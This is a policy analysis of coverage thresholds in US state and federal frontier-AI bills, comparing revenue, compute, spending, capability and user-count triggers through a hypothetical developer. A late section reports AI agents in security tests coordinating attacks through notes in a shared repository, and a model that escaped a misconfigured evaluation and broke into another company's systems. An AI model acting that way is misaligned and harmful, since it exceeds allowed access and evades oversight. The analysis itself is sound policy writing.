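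This is CSIS's inference from the numbers, and the bill's wording only partly supports it. The $100 million figure covers computing for foundation models the company has developed. Halden could argue that a failed experiment produced no such model and shouldn't count. If a court agreed, a developer might spend far more than $100 million on research and report a much smaller figure.

Illinois considered the same design before it chose a revenue test. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* originally covered developers of a single model that cost at least $100 million in computing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which the sponsor filed in April 2025, combined a $5 million threshold for one model with a $100 million threshold for total computing. It used prices from the start of training for the $5 million threshold, so a developer could tell in advance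 whether a model met it. For the $100 million total, it used prices from when the developer used the computing, as Michigan's bill does. Three days after the sponsor filed the amendment, the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025).

Michigan's bill, whose duties would have started on January 1, 2026, has not moved far either. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, described it as not close to final approval and thinks legislators may drop its coverage of cheaper models, as New York's did.

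SB 3444, another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, applies to developers of models that either exceed 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. It would protect them from liability for critical harms if they meet certain conditions, including publishing a safety protocol. A broad threshold does not burden companies, because it determines who may claim this protection.

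The table compares the tests for four versions of Halden. It assumes that Halden did all the training within the past 12 months and that 10^26 operations cost $70 million.

| Halden's training | Revenue last year | Illinois SB 315 and Massachusetts S. 2630 | Great American AI Act draft | Michigan H.B. 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 3 × 10^26 operations ($210 million) | $40 million | Short reports only | Neither | Framework |
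| One model, 3 × 10^26 operations ($210 million) | $60 million | Short reports only | Short reports only | Framework |
| One model, 1.1 × 10^26 operations ($77 million) | $700 million | Framework | Framework | Exempt |
| Five models, 4 × 10^25 operations each ($140 million in all) | $700 million | Exempt | Exempt | Framework |

### What start-up groups argue

Groups that lobby for start-ups doubt that an exemption protects them as much as legislators suppose. Engine, one such group, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a standard written for the companies with the most resources "still impacts the startups that build on top of them". Its larger complaint is that state rules are inconsistent. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 session, and a start-up with users in a dozen states may face a dozen sets of rules.

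Engine doesn't explain how a duty to publish a framework would affect a start-up that only uses a covered developer's model. The developer might raise its prices or restrict what customers can do, but a document costing a few million dollars would have little effect on the prices of a company with $500 million in sales. The complaint about inconsistency applies more to AI laws in general than to these laws, because California, New York and Illinois use the same two figures and a start-up can check whether it is covered in all three states at once.

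*AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicts that H.B. 4668 and a companion bill creating new crimes would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. This is hard to accept for H.B. 4668 because few companies spend $100 million a year on training. The bill's definition of a large developer also doesn't depend on where the company is based, so moving wouldn't clearly free it from the duty.

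### Laboratories without revenue

The most serious objection to a revenue test is that it can exempt companies that are rich but sell little, because investment isn't revenue. Suppose Halden raises $3 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. It could easily afford to write a framework, and its training run used three times the compute cutoff, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois wouldn't require it to publish one.

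The lighter duties do little to fill this gap. In Illinois, a developer must publish its short report when it makes a model available to others, so if Halden never does, it publishes nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the Act mostly defines these as events that have already caused death, injury or other serious harm. Only large frontier developers must give state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

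Defenders of a revenue test can fairly argue that a company with few customers has few users who might misuse its model for weapons or cyberattacks. The argument is weaker for the other matters that a framework must address, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and what it does if a model in internal use gets around human oversight, because those dangers don't depend on sales.

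Supporters of a revenue test can also reply that investors will eventually want a return, so a successful laboratory will start selling and cross the revenue threshold. But the laboratory may spend years on research first, and the calendar-year rule would delay coverage further after sales began.

A third reply is that legislators can fix the problem if it becomes serious. California's legislature took this approach in SB 53, though an earlier draft of the bill would have gone slightly further. It would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS suggests that Michigan could adopt this clause and drop the $5 million test. This approach would be slow, since the attorney general could not bring any developers under the law until the legislature passed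 a new one.

S. 2630 would have the Massachusetts attorney general recommend updates to the revenue test each year so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is plainly well resourced, so exempting it because its revenue is low runs against the bill's own aim. Legislators could correct this without affecting small start-ups by requiring a framework from any developer above 10^26 operations that had either $500 million in revenue or, say, $200 million in computing costs over the past year. The second condition would cover the well-funded version of Halden and still exempt a start-up that had spent most of its money on one $70 million run.

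A bill the Massachusetts Senate was considering in July, *Senate No. 3178*, would have set up a commission to study, among other things, what level of "research spending, revenue or computing power" should bring closer state scrutiny. The amendment that added the 120-day evaluations removed the commission.

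## Tests based on spending on AI development

A spending test adds up everything a company spends on AI research and development over a stated period, so it can cover a laboratory that sells nothing. Unlike Michigan's compute-cost test, it can also count salaries, data and security work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest argument for spending tests in a July 2025 paper that also raised many of the objections to counting compute. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a threshold that included a spending test. A month later, members of the House included a different spending test in the FRONTIER Act.

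### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to the companies building the most powerful models, and that a company's characteristics should decide whether it must comply. Their main reason is that many of the dangers don't come from any single model. Rules about how to test a model would not stop a foreign government from stealing a poorly guarded training method and building powerful models of its own, or an unvetted new employee from sabotaging a developer's safety systems.

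Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose Halden has one model that can carry out long tasks on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker model that has learned unpublished data about making biological weapons. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but together they could help an attacker far more than either could alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar worry about hundreds of small models working in parallel, each trained with far less compute than the cutoff.

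Some supporters of spending-based tests compare AI with banking. US regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a medicine takes years to develop and doesn't change after it ships. They supervise banks largely as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Frontier AI looks more like banking to these supporters, because developers keep updating their models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

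Regulating the company also makes it less important to define a "new model". The FRONTIER Act requires a public report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so officials must write criteria for which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a developer disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. It might also have to disclose major decisions between these regular disclosures.

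They reject the main alternative, regulating how people use AI. A user usually can't detect that a model learned during training to deceive people, and rules on use would burden many more businesses. A 2025 Texas bill defined a high-risk "decision" so broadly that a small firm might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

Most of these arguments concern what a law should require rather than which developers should have to comply. A statute could use a compute cutoff to select a developer and then regulate its conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a mixed design a possible intermediate step. The case for a spending threshold therefore depends on the further claim that spending identifies frontier developers more reliably than training compute does.

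OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model, in September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside the bill's compute threshold. A test based on OpenAI's total spending would have had the same result whichever model the company released. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten US firms at the frontier in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They expect that group to change much more slowly than training methods do. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups and let a government with few AI experts concentrate on a handful of companies.

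A spending test would miss some developers of dangerous models if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future where models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt that these limits would work without close international cooperation. They put more faith in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

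### A sample threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate their idea with two definitions. The first covers the activity of developing or training advanced AI models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. The second covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on that activity in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend more than that in the current one.

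Including planned spending avoids the delay that the state revenue tests create. If Halden raised $3 billion and budgeted $1.2 billion for AI development this year, the law would apply to it at once. But a budget is internal and the company can revise it, so a regulator would struggle to prove what Halden had planned. Halden could budget $950 million and then spend more than the threshold, but the law would still cover it the following January because the previous year's spending also counts.

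The authors offer this wording only as an illustration. They say legislators could change the dollar figure, count only spending on computing, or require both a spending total and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act takes this last approach and adds a small revenue requirement. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the bill from the broader Great American AI Act draft, which had used revenue alone to separate its tiers.

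The new bill has three tiers, and each higher tier keeps the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
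| Very large frontier developer | As above, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in expenditures | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate |

In the middle tier, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. In the top tier, a licensed organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, and must report at least every six months. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, which was preparing comments for the sponsors, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

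Whether the bill requires a framework depends much more on a developer's spending than on its revenue. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, while California, New York and Illinois require $500 million in a single year. The spending threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, one-third of the annual rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample.

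The bill only partly closes the gap for rich laboratories that sell little, although the Canary Institute's post credits it with closing that gap. Suppose Halden spends $1 billion a year, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. Halden becomes a frontier developer, but without $50 million in revenue it does not have to publish a framework. As in Illinois, it also does not have to publish a report on a model that it never makes available to others.

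Halden would have to report critical safety incidents, which the bill defines more broadly than Illinois does. They include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The reports to the government would be confidential, so the public would still learn little about Halden.

The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so it's unclear whether interest would count for a company like Halden. If Halden kept $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $40 million a year and pass $50 million within 15 months. Companies outside finance usually report interest separately from sales revenue, so Halden could argue that its interest doesn't count. Removing the revenue condition would avoid the dispute and have little effect on start-ups, because few of them spend $1 billion in three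 years.

### What counts as spending

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines AI-related development expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. "Incurred" means that a developer must count a bill it owes but hasn't yet paid.

The definition applies regardless of how a company treats the cost in its accounts or tax returns. Suppose Halden buys $600 million of chips for training. Its accountants would normally spread the cost over the years it expects to use them. Under the bill, the whole $600 million counts when Halden pays or becomes liable to pay. Otherwise, two companies with the same chips could reach the threshold years apart because one rented them and the other bought them.

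The meaning of "attributable" is harder to settle. The bill's list doesn't include the cost of running finished models for customers, yet companies often use the same chips to train models and to run them. If Halden used its chips for training 60% of the time and for customers' requests the rest of the time, it could argue that only $360 million of the purchase counted. The bill provides no method for dividing the cost. Salaries raise the same problem when engineers work on both research and customer products.

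A spending test replaces disputes about what counts as training with disputes about accounting. Accountants have more experience with these, since companies already separate research costs from other costs when they claim tax relief. But the bill counts what a company pays, whereas Michigan's bill values computing at market prices. If a cloud company invested in Halden and sold it computing at half price, Halden would approach the $1 billion threshold more slowly than a competitor doing identical work. If Halden paid in shares, the two sides might disagree about how much it had paid.

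The definition also uses the term "artificial intelligence" broadly. The bill takes the term's meaning from a 2020 federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A carmaker's work on self-driving software would count towards the $1 billion, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would count only work on general-purpose models. The carmaker would still have no duties under the FRONTIER Act unless it also trained a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations.

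### The monthly test and the 90-day deadline

On the first day of each month, a company would have to check whether its spending and revenue over the preceding 36 months, together with its affiliates', exceed the thresholds. If they do, it would have 90 days to publish its framework. Companies that qualify when the bill becomes law or soon afterwards would have until one year after enactment.

Suppose the law has been in force for several years, and Halden starts spending $100 million a month on AI development in January. Its total reaches $1 billion at the end of October. If it has enough revenue, it becomes a large frontier developer on November 1 and must publish its framework by January 30. The results of the state revenue tests, by contrast, update only once a year.

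The long window also keeps a company covered after it cuts spending. If Halden spent $1.2 billion in its first year and nothing afterwards, it would stay above the threshold until the end of March in the fourth year. This makes sense because people may still be using the company's model. Under Michigan's 12-month window, it would stop being covered much sooner.

A three-year total is somewhat harder to calculate than last year's revenue, and a company close to the threshold would have to update it every month. That is a modest burden for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The bill is less clear about a company that drops below the threshold and later rises above it again. The 90 days run from when the company "first qualifies", and the bill doesn't specify whether it gets another 90 days the second time.

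### Anthropic's proposal and the leaked draft

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June as a proposal for governments, mainly the US federal government. It would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and risk reports, and independent evaluators would examine their models.

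Anthropic's proposal is quite different from the FRONTIER Act because a developer has to meet only one of its tests, revenue or spending. A laboratory with no revenue would have to publish a framework once it spent more than $1 billion a year. The proposal counts only revenue derived from AI, which excludes a supermarket's grocery sales, but legislators would have to decide what qualifies. For example, it is hard to determine how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI when the ads appear beside AI-written answers.

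The table applies four tests to different versions of Halden. In each version, spending and revenue stayed the same for the past three years, Halden expects no change this year, and all its revenue comes from AI. The table assumes that a law attached a framework duty to Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample.

| Halden's largest model | AI development spending per year | Revenue per year | California and Illinois | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
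|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations | $1.5 billion | None | No framework | Framework | No framework | Framework |
| 3 × 10^26 operations | $400 million | $40 million | No framework | No framework | Framework | No framework |
| 3 × 10^26 operations | $200 million | $700 million | Framework | No framework | No framework | Framework |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $1.5 billion | $700 million | No framework | Framework | No framework | Framework |

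The third row matters because the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the override targets. A company with strong sales and modest research spending could therefore lose its state duty to publish a framework without gaining a federal one. The second version of Halden would go from having no framework duty to having a federal one.

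In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft kept the 10^25 cutoff, judging by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reports the investor David Sacks's objection that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups.

It is less clear whether the draft kept the $500 million and $1 billion tests. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". This suggests that the company tests survived, although Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Sacks's objection suggests that the tests were dropped, because with them in place, a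 start-up that trained a model above 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the draft until it had become a very large business. If the draft did drop them, the objection is strong, because a run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices.

Other critics thought the draft was too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the language on overriding state laws and that other parts could improve.

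### Large companies that are only exploring AI

The experts who advised California in 2025 warned that thresholds based on a company's characteristics could cover very large, established companies from other industries that were "simply exploring the use of AI", because such thresholds may not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business. For example, a bank with 200,000 employees would meet a headcount test even if its only AI project were a customer-service chatbot.

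This objection is strong against headcount or total revenue used alone, but much weaker against the tests in this section. A test that counted only spending on AI development would not cover Halden's bank, because building a chatbot on someone else's model costs far less than $1 billion. A bank that spent $1 billion on fraud-detection software could meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, but the 10^26 requirement would exclude it. The experts criticised "customary" company measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so their criticism does not rule out a measure designed around AI spending.

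The FRONTIER Act largely follows LawAI's advice to combine compute with other tools, such as tiered requirements and exemptions. It therefore has the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan identified in compute cutoffs. A company that spent $10 billion on AI but kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the act. Even if a company qualifies, its framework has to cover only its models above the cutoff, so a large group of smaller models working together could fall outside it.

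The experts' other concerns apply more directly to spending. They thought monetary cost was hard to compare across developers, as the example of discounted computing shows. They also warned that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, citing an earlier New York AI rule that few companies appeared to follow. Outsiders have even more trouble checking a private company's research budget than its revenue.

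The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem. Large frontier developers would have to register, the government would publish the list, and a company that failed to register would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Private companies would also have to identify anyone who owns 5% or more of them. But the Canary Institute's post points out that the bill gives the new office in the Commerce Department no power to demand documents. If a company near the threshold stayed off the list, the office would have little ability to check its accounts. The Attorney General could sue and seek the records in court, but would first need some reason to suspect the company.

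### The bill's prospects

The full House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by mid-September 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. A day earlier, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer had led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

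Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it and could change any of its figures, including the $50 million revenue condition. Until Congress enacts a version, the state laws and their revenue tests remain in force.

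## Triggers based on capability or number of users

Legislators worry about models that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Compute, revenue and spending measure that ability only indirectly. A capability trigger is based on the ability itself, which is assessed by evaluating the model or comparing it with others. Some proposals also use the number of users as a trigger, because a model's everyday behavior matters more when millions of people rely on it.

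The main US proposals with capability triggers would impose duties other than publishing a safety framework. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require companies to give the government access to dangerous models before release. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require them to disclose facts about each model. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can volunteer their models for review.

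### The case for measuring ability

The FRONTIER Act shows a problem with laws based only on model size. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's and, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), covers only risks from a "frontier model". Since a frontier model must exceed 10^26 operations, a model below that threshold would not pose a catastrophic risk under the act, even if it gave an attacker the same help as a larger one.

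A capability test would treat the two models alike. It would also detect gains from reinforcement learning that adds little to a model's compute total.

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) argues that dangerous abilities are about to spread. It describes models that can find and exploit severe software vulnerabilities on their own, faster than people can, and says that only a few known models are believed to have these abilities so far. It also says the law needs a way to determine a model's abilities before its public release. If smaller developers acquire the same abilities, a size test will miss them.

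### The Secure AI Act

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in July 2026. It covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The bill has no compute, revenue or spending test. Covering combined systems partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about models that are more dangerous together than apart.

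A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design and periodically reassess the evaluations that determine which abilities count. Five federal officials would choose some of its members, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including some from AI developers.

A company would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. It would also have to list the model in a public registry. A company that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's security guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access.

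The NSA could not block a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It also notes that the bill has no process for settling disagreements over test results, and says the bill is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

The bill is less clear about who decides whether a model is covered. The Board designs the evaluations, but the definition doesn't refer to them, and the access duty applies even if they aren't ready. Because the company must act three weeks before release, in practice it has to judge its own model first. In the first months, it might have to decide what "high levels of performance" means without an official test.

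The public would learn which models were on the registry, but not how their developers manage the risks. A model that a company used only internally would trigger neither duty, because both apply when the company puts a model on the market.

### The four triggers in H.R. 8094

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) in March 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. It would cover a company that offers the use of a foundation model meeting any one of these conditions:

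- The model exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", strong abilities that might significantly endanger security, the country's economic security, consumers, civil rights, or public health or safety.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

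To count as a foundation model, a model must generally have at least a billion parameters and be designed for a wide range of tasks. A model with safety features still counts, so a company couldn't avoid the law by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write the detailed rules within a year of enactment, and they would apply 90 days later. The FTC would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it is covered before taking enforcement action. The FTC could also change the numerical thresholds, but the bill mistakenly refers to the number of "monthly output instances" in the first trigger, which contains no number. The drafters may have replaced an earlier trigger and forgotten to change the cross-reference.

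Covered companies would have to disclose where their training data came from, what the model is for, its known limitations, how it performed on standard tests, and how much computing they used. They would also have to describe the model's precautions on subjects such as biological weapons, cybersecurity, elections and lending. The law firm Alston & Bird compares these disclosures with California's, which include a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. H.R. 8094's list doesn't include one. A reader could learn how a model scored on a weapons test, but the company wouldn't have to say what score would make it delay a release.

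This bill's capability trigger is also much broader than the one in Warner's bill. A general-purpose model that ranks job applicants well could pose a significant risk to civil rights if an employer misused it. If that risk is enough to trigger the requirements, this bill would cover nearly every general-purpose model that businesses find useful, including those from start-ups. Small businesses and companies less than a year old would get a three-month grace period without penalties, but no exemption.

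Opponents have focused on enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) quotes Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, who thinks the bill would mainly create new grounds for suing AI companies. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, said companies might be wary of letting the agency write the rules while critics accuse it of politicisation.

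### The executive order's secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order refers to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. It tells agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes covered. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

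The order creates no duty, but a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both events may have put pressure on developers to volunteer their next models.

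In August the administration completed the framework for these reviews but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Because the framework excludes open models, capability alone doesn't determine whether a model is included. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover capable Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, although officials could use other tools against them. As of mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unresolved.

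There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a published cyber benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But a coverage threshold is meant to let a company work out whether the rule applies to it, and secrecy prevents that. A critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* objects that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers wouldn't know whether the order covered the model they were training. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it tests for and the level at which a model is covered.

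### Counting users

Dean Ball, who made the case with Ramakrishnan for regulating companies, also wrote a model law that uses a user count. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets separate thresholds for two documents.

A developer would have to publish a "model behavior specification" if it had at least 25 million monthly US users and minors might foreseeably use its products. The specification sets out how the developer wants its model to behave, including which rules the model must never break and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. An annex must cover the protection of minors from sexual content, unlawful contact and encouragement of self-harm. A developer of a language model designed primarily for children would have to publish a specification regardless of its number of users.

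The user count is meant to capture how many people, especially children, a model's ordinary behavior affects. Harms from that behavior occur in individual conversations, so they grow with the number of users. But one capable user is enough to make a biological weapon, so a user count is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Ball therefore doesn't use it for the safety framework requirement, which applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months. The FRONTIER Act later used the same spending figure.

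Ball's user count is an average over the preceding 12 months, which delays coverage for a product that grows quickly. If Halden launched a chatbot in January and gained 4 million US users every month, it would pass H.R. 8094's threshold of 10 million in March. Its 12-month average wouldn't reach Ball's threshold of 25 million until the end of December, when the chatbot would have 48 million users. Halden would then have about four months to publish its specification.

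The two proposals also count users differently. Ball counts people in the US who log in or send a request to the developer's system. If an airline's app passes customers' questions to Halden's model, Halden could argue that the airline sent the requests and that its customers don't count. H.R. 8094 explicitly counts such customers.

### A small model with dangerous abilities

Suppose Halden trains a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters, using 6 × 10^24 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing would cost about $4.2 million. Much of the training is practice on security problems, and the model can break into hospital networks without human help. Halden has 200,000 monthly users and doesn't offer the model for download.

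| Test | Requirement | Halden | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | 6 × 10^24; $8 million | No |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | $5 million of computing on one model and $100 million in 12 months | $4.2 million; $15 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act's framework tier | Over 10^26 operations, and over 36 months more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | 6 × 10^24; $12 million; $60 million | No |
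| Anthropic's June proposal | Over 10^25 operations, and a yearly $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI spending | 6 × 10^24; $8 million; $20 million | No |
| Ball's draft, safety framework | $1 billion in AI research spending over 36 months | $60 million | No |
| Ball's draft, behavior specification | 25 million monthly US users | 200,000 | No |
| H.R. 8094, size triggers | 10 million monthly users or downloads, or 10^26 operations | 200,000; none; 6 × 10^24 | No |
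| H.R. 8094, capability trigger | High performance at risky tasks | Breaks into hospital networks | Yes |
| Secure AI Act | High performance at tasks posing a serious risk | Breaks into hospital networks | Yes |

Halden would have to give the NSA access under Warner's bill and publish the disclosures required by H.R. 8094. Under the executive order, it could ask whether its model was covered, and the answer would depend on the secret threshold. None of these rules would require it to publish a safety framework, although its model has the kind of ability that frameworks address. A state could close this gap by requiring a framework from any developer that met either the state's existing size tests or a capability trigger.

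A capability trigger would work only if somebody tested the model. If Halden sold it as a coding assistant and never checked whether it could hack, Halden and the state might not realise that the law applied.

### Learning the answer after training

Halden can't measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists, so a capability trigger fails California's criterion that developers should be able to tell early whether a law applies.

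A test after training comes early enough for Warner's bill, which requires access three weeks before release. But a safety framework should already be in place during training, because it covers the protection of unreleased weights and the internal use of models. If Halden began writing one only after an alarming test, the model might spend months on the developer's servers without a published plan for keeping it secure.

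Testing partly trained versions would give an earlier warning. The executive order lets developers ask about models in development, but officials reportedly told companies in August to submit models as close to release as possible. Legislators could also limit the problem by applying the duty to the developer once one of its models meets the trigger. Halden's framework would then have to cover every later model, so only that first model would be identified late.

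### Tests that miss what a model can do

An evaluation measures what the testers managed to get a model to do. The model might do much more with better instructions, extra software tools or a little more training. Heim and Koessler's evidence on improvements after pre-training suggests how large the difference can be.

Tests of a single AI agent can also miss abilities that appear when agents work in groups. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises OpenAI researchers' account of an incident during security tests of an unreleased model. Agents that were struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared software repository, where they exchanged partial attacks and divided up the work. Testing one agent alone would probably have understated what the group could do.

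Developers also have little reason to look hard for an ability that would bring them under a law. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" addresses this by covering hidden abilities, but it doesn't limit how much modification to consider. Halden could spend six months on further training without proving that its model could never become dangerous. H.R. 8094's "easily modified" is more workable, though the bill doesn't define it. A regulator could set a spending limit. For example, it could count only the abilities a skilled team could bring out with $100,000 of computing.

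Testing for dangerous abilities is itself risky. Nolan also reports that one of Meta's models gained internet access during a security evaluation because a contractor had set up the evaluation wrongly, and then broke into another company's systems. Requiring every small developer to run such tests to learn whether a law applied would make accidents like this more likely.

### Comparing a model with today's best

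Some definitions cover any model that matches the most advanced ones, rather than listing dangerous abilities. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and calls this "a moving relative benchmark". A statute using that wording would have to specify the date that "today" refers to.

Suppose the best model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability when a law passes, and the best model a year later scores 85. Halden then releases a model that scores 62. Halden is covered if the law compares its model with the best models at enactment, but exempt if the law compares it with the best models at release. The exemption would apply even though Halden's model is slightly better at hacking than any that existed when the law passed.

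A fixed date has the opposite drawback, because ordinary models will eventually pass 60 and the law will cover more and more developers. A moving comparison makes sense if the aim is to examine unfamiliar abilities. But safety frameworks deal with particular known dangers, such as help with weapons, so a fixed level suits them better, as long as somebody reviews it regularly.

Warner's bill and H.R. 8094 refer to risky tasks instead of rival models, so they don't need to name a date. But the Board or the FTC would still have to choose a standard for "high levels of performance," such as a human expert's performance or the best existing model's.

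### Screening by compute first

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second, which would reduce most of these problems. Halden would know before training whether it had to run the tests, and developers of small models would never have to pay for them.

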